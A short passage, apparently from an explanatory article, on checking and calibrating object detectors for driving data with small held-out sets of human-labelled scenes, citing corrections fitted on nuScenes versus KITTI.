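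For detectors, a small set of human labels is the most direct check. The corrections that Feng and colleagues fitted on 1% of the nuScenes data worked far better than those fitted on KITTI. If a company also adapts the detector, it should fit the correction afterwards, on labelled scenes that the detector hasn't trained on. It could also use those scenes to choose which epoch to keep and to check whether the adapted detector is better than the original.
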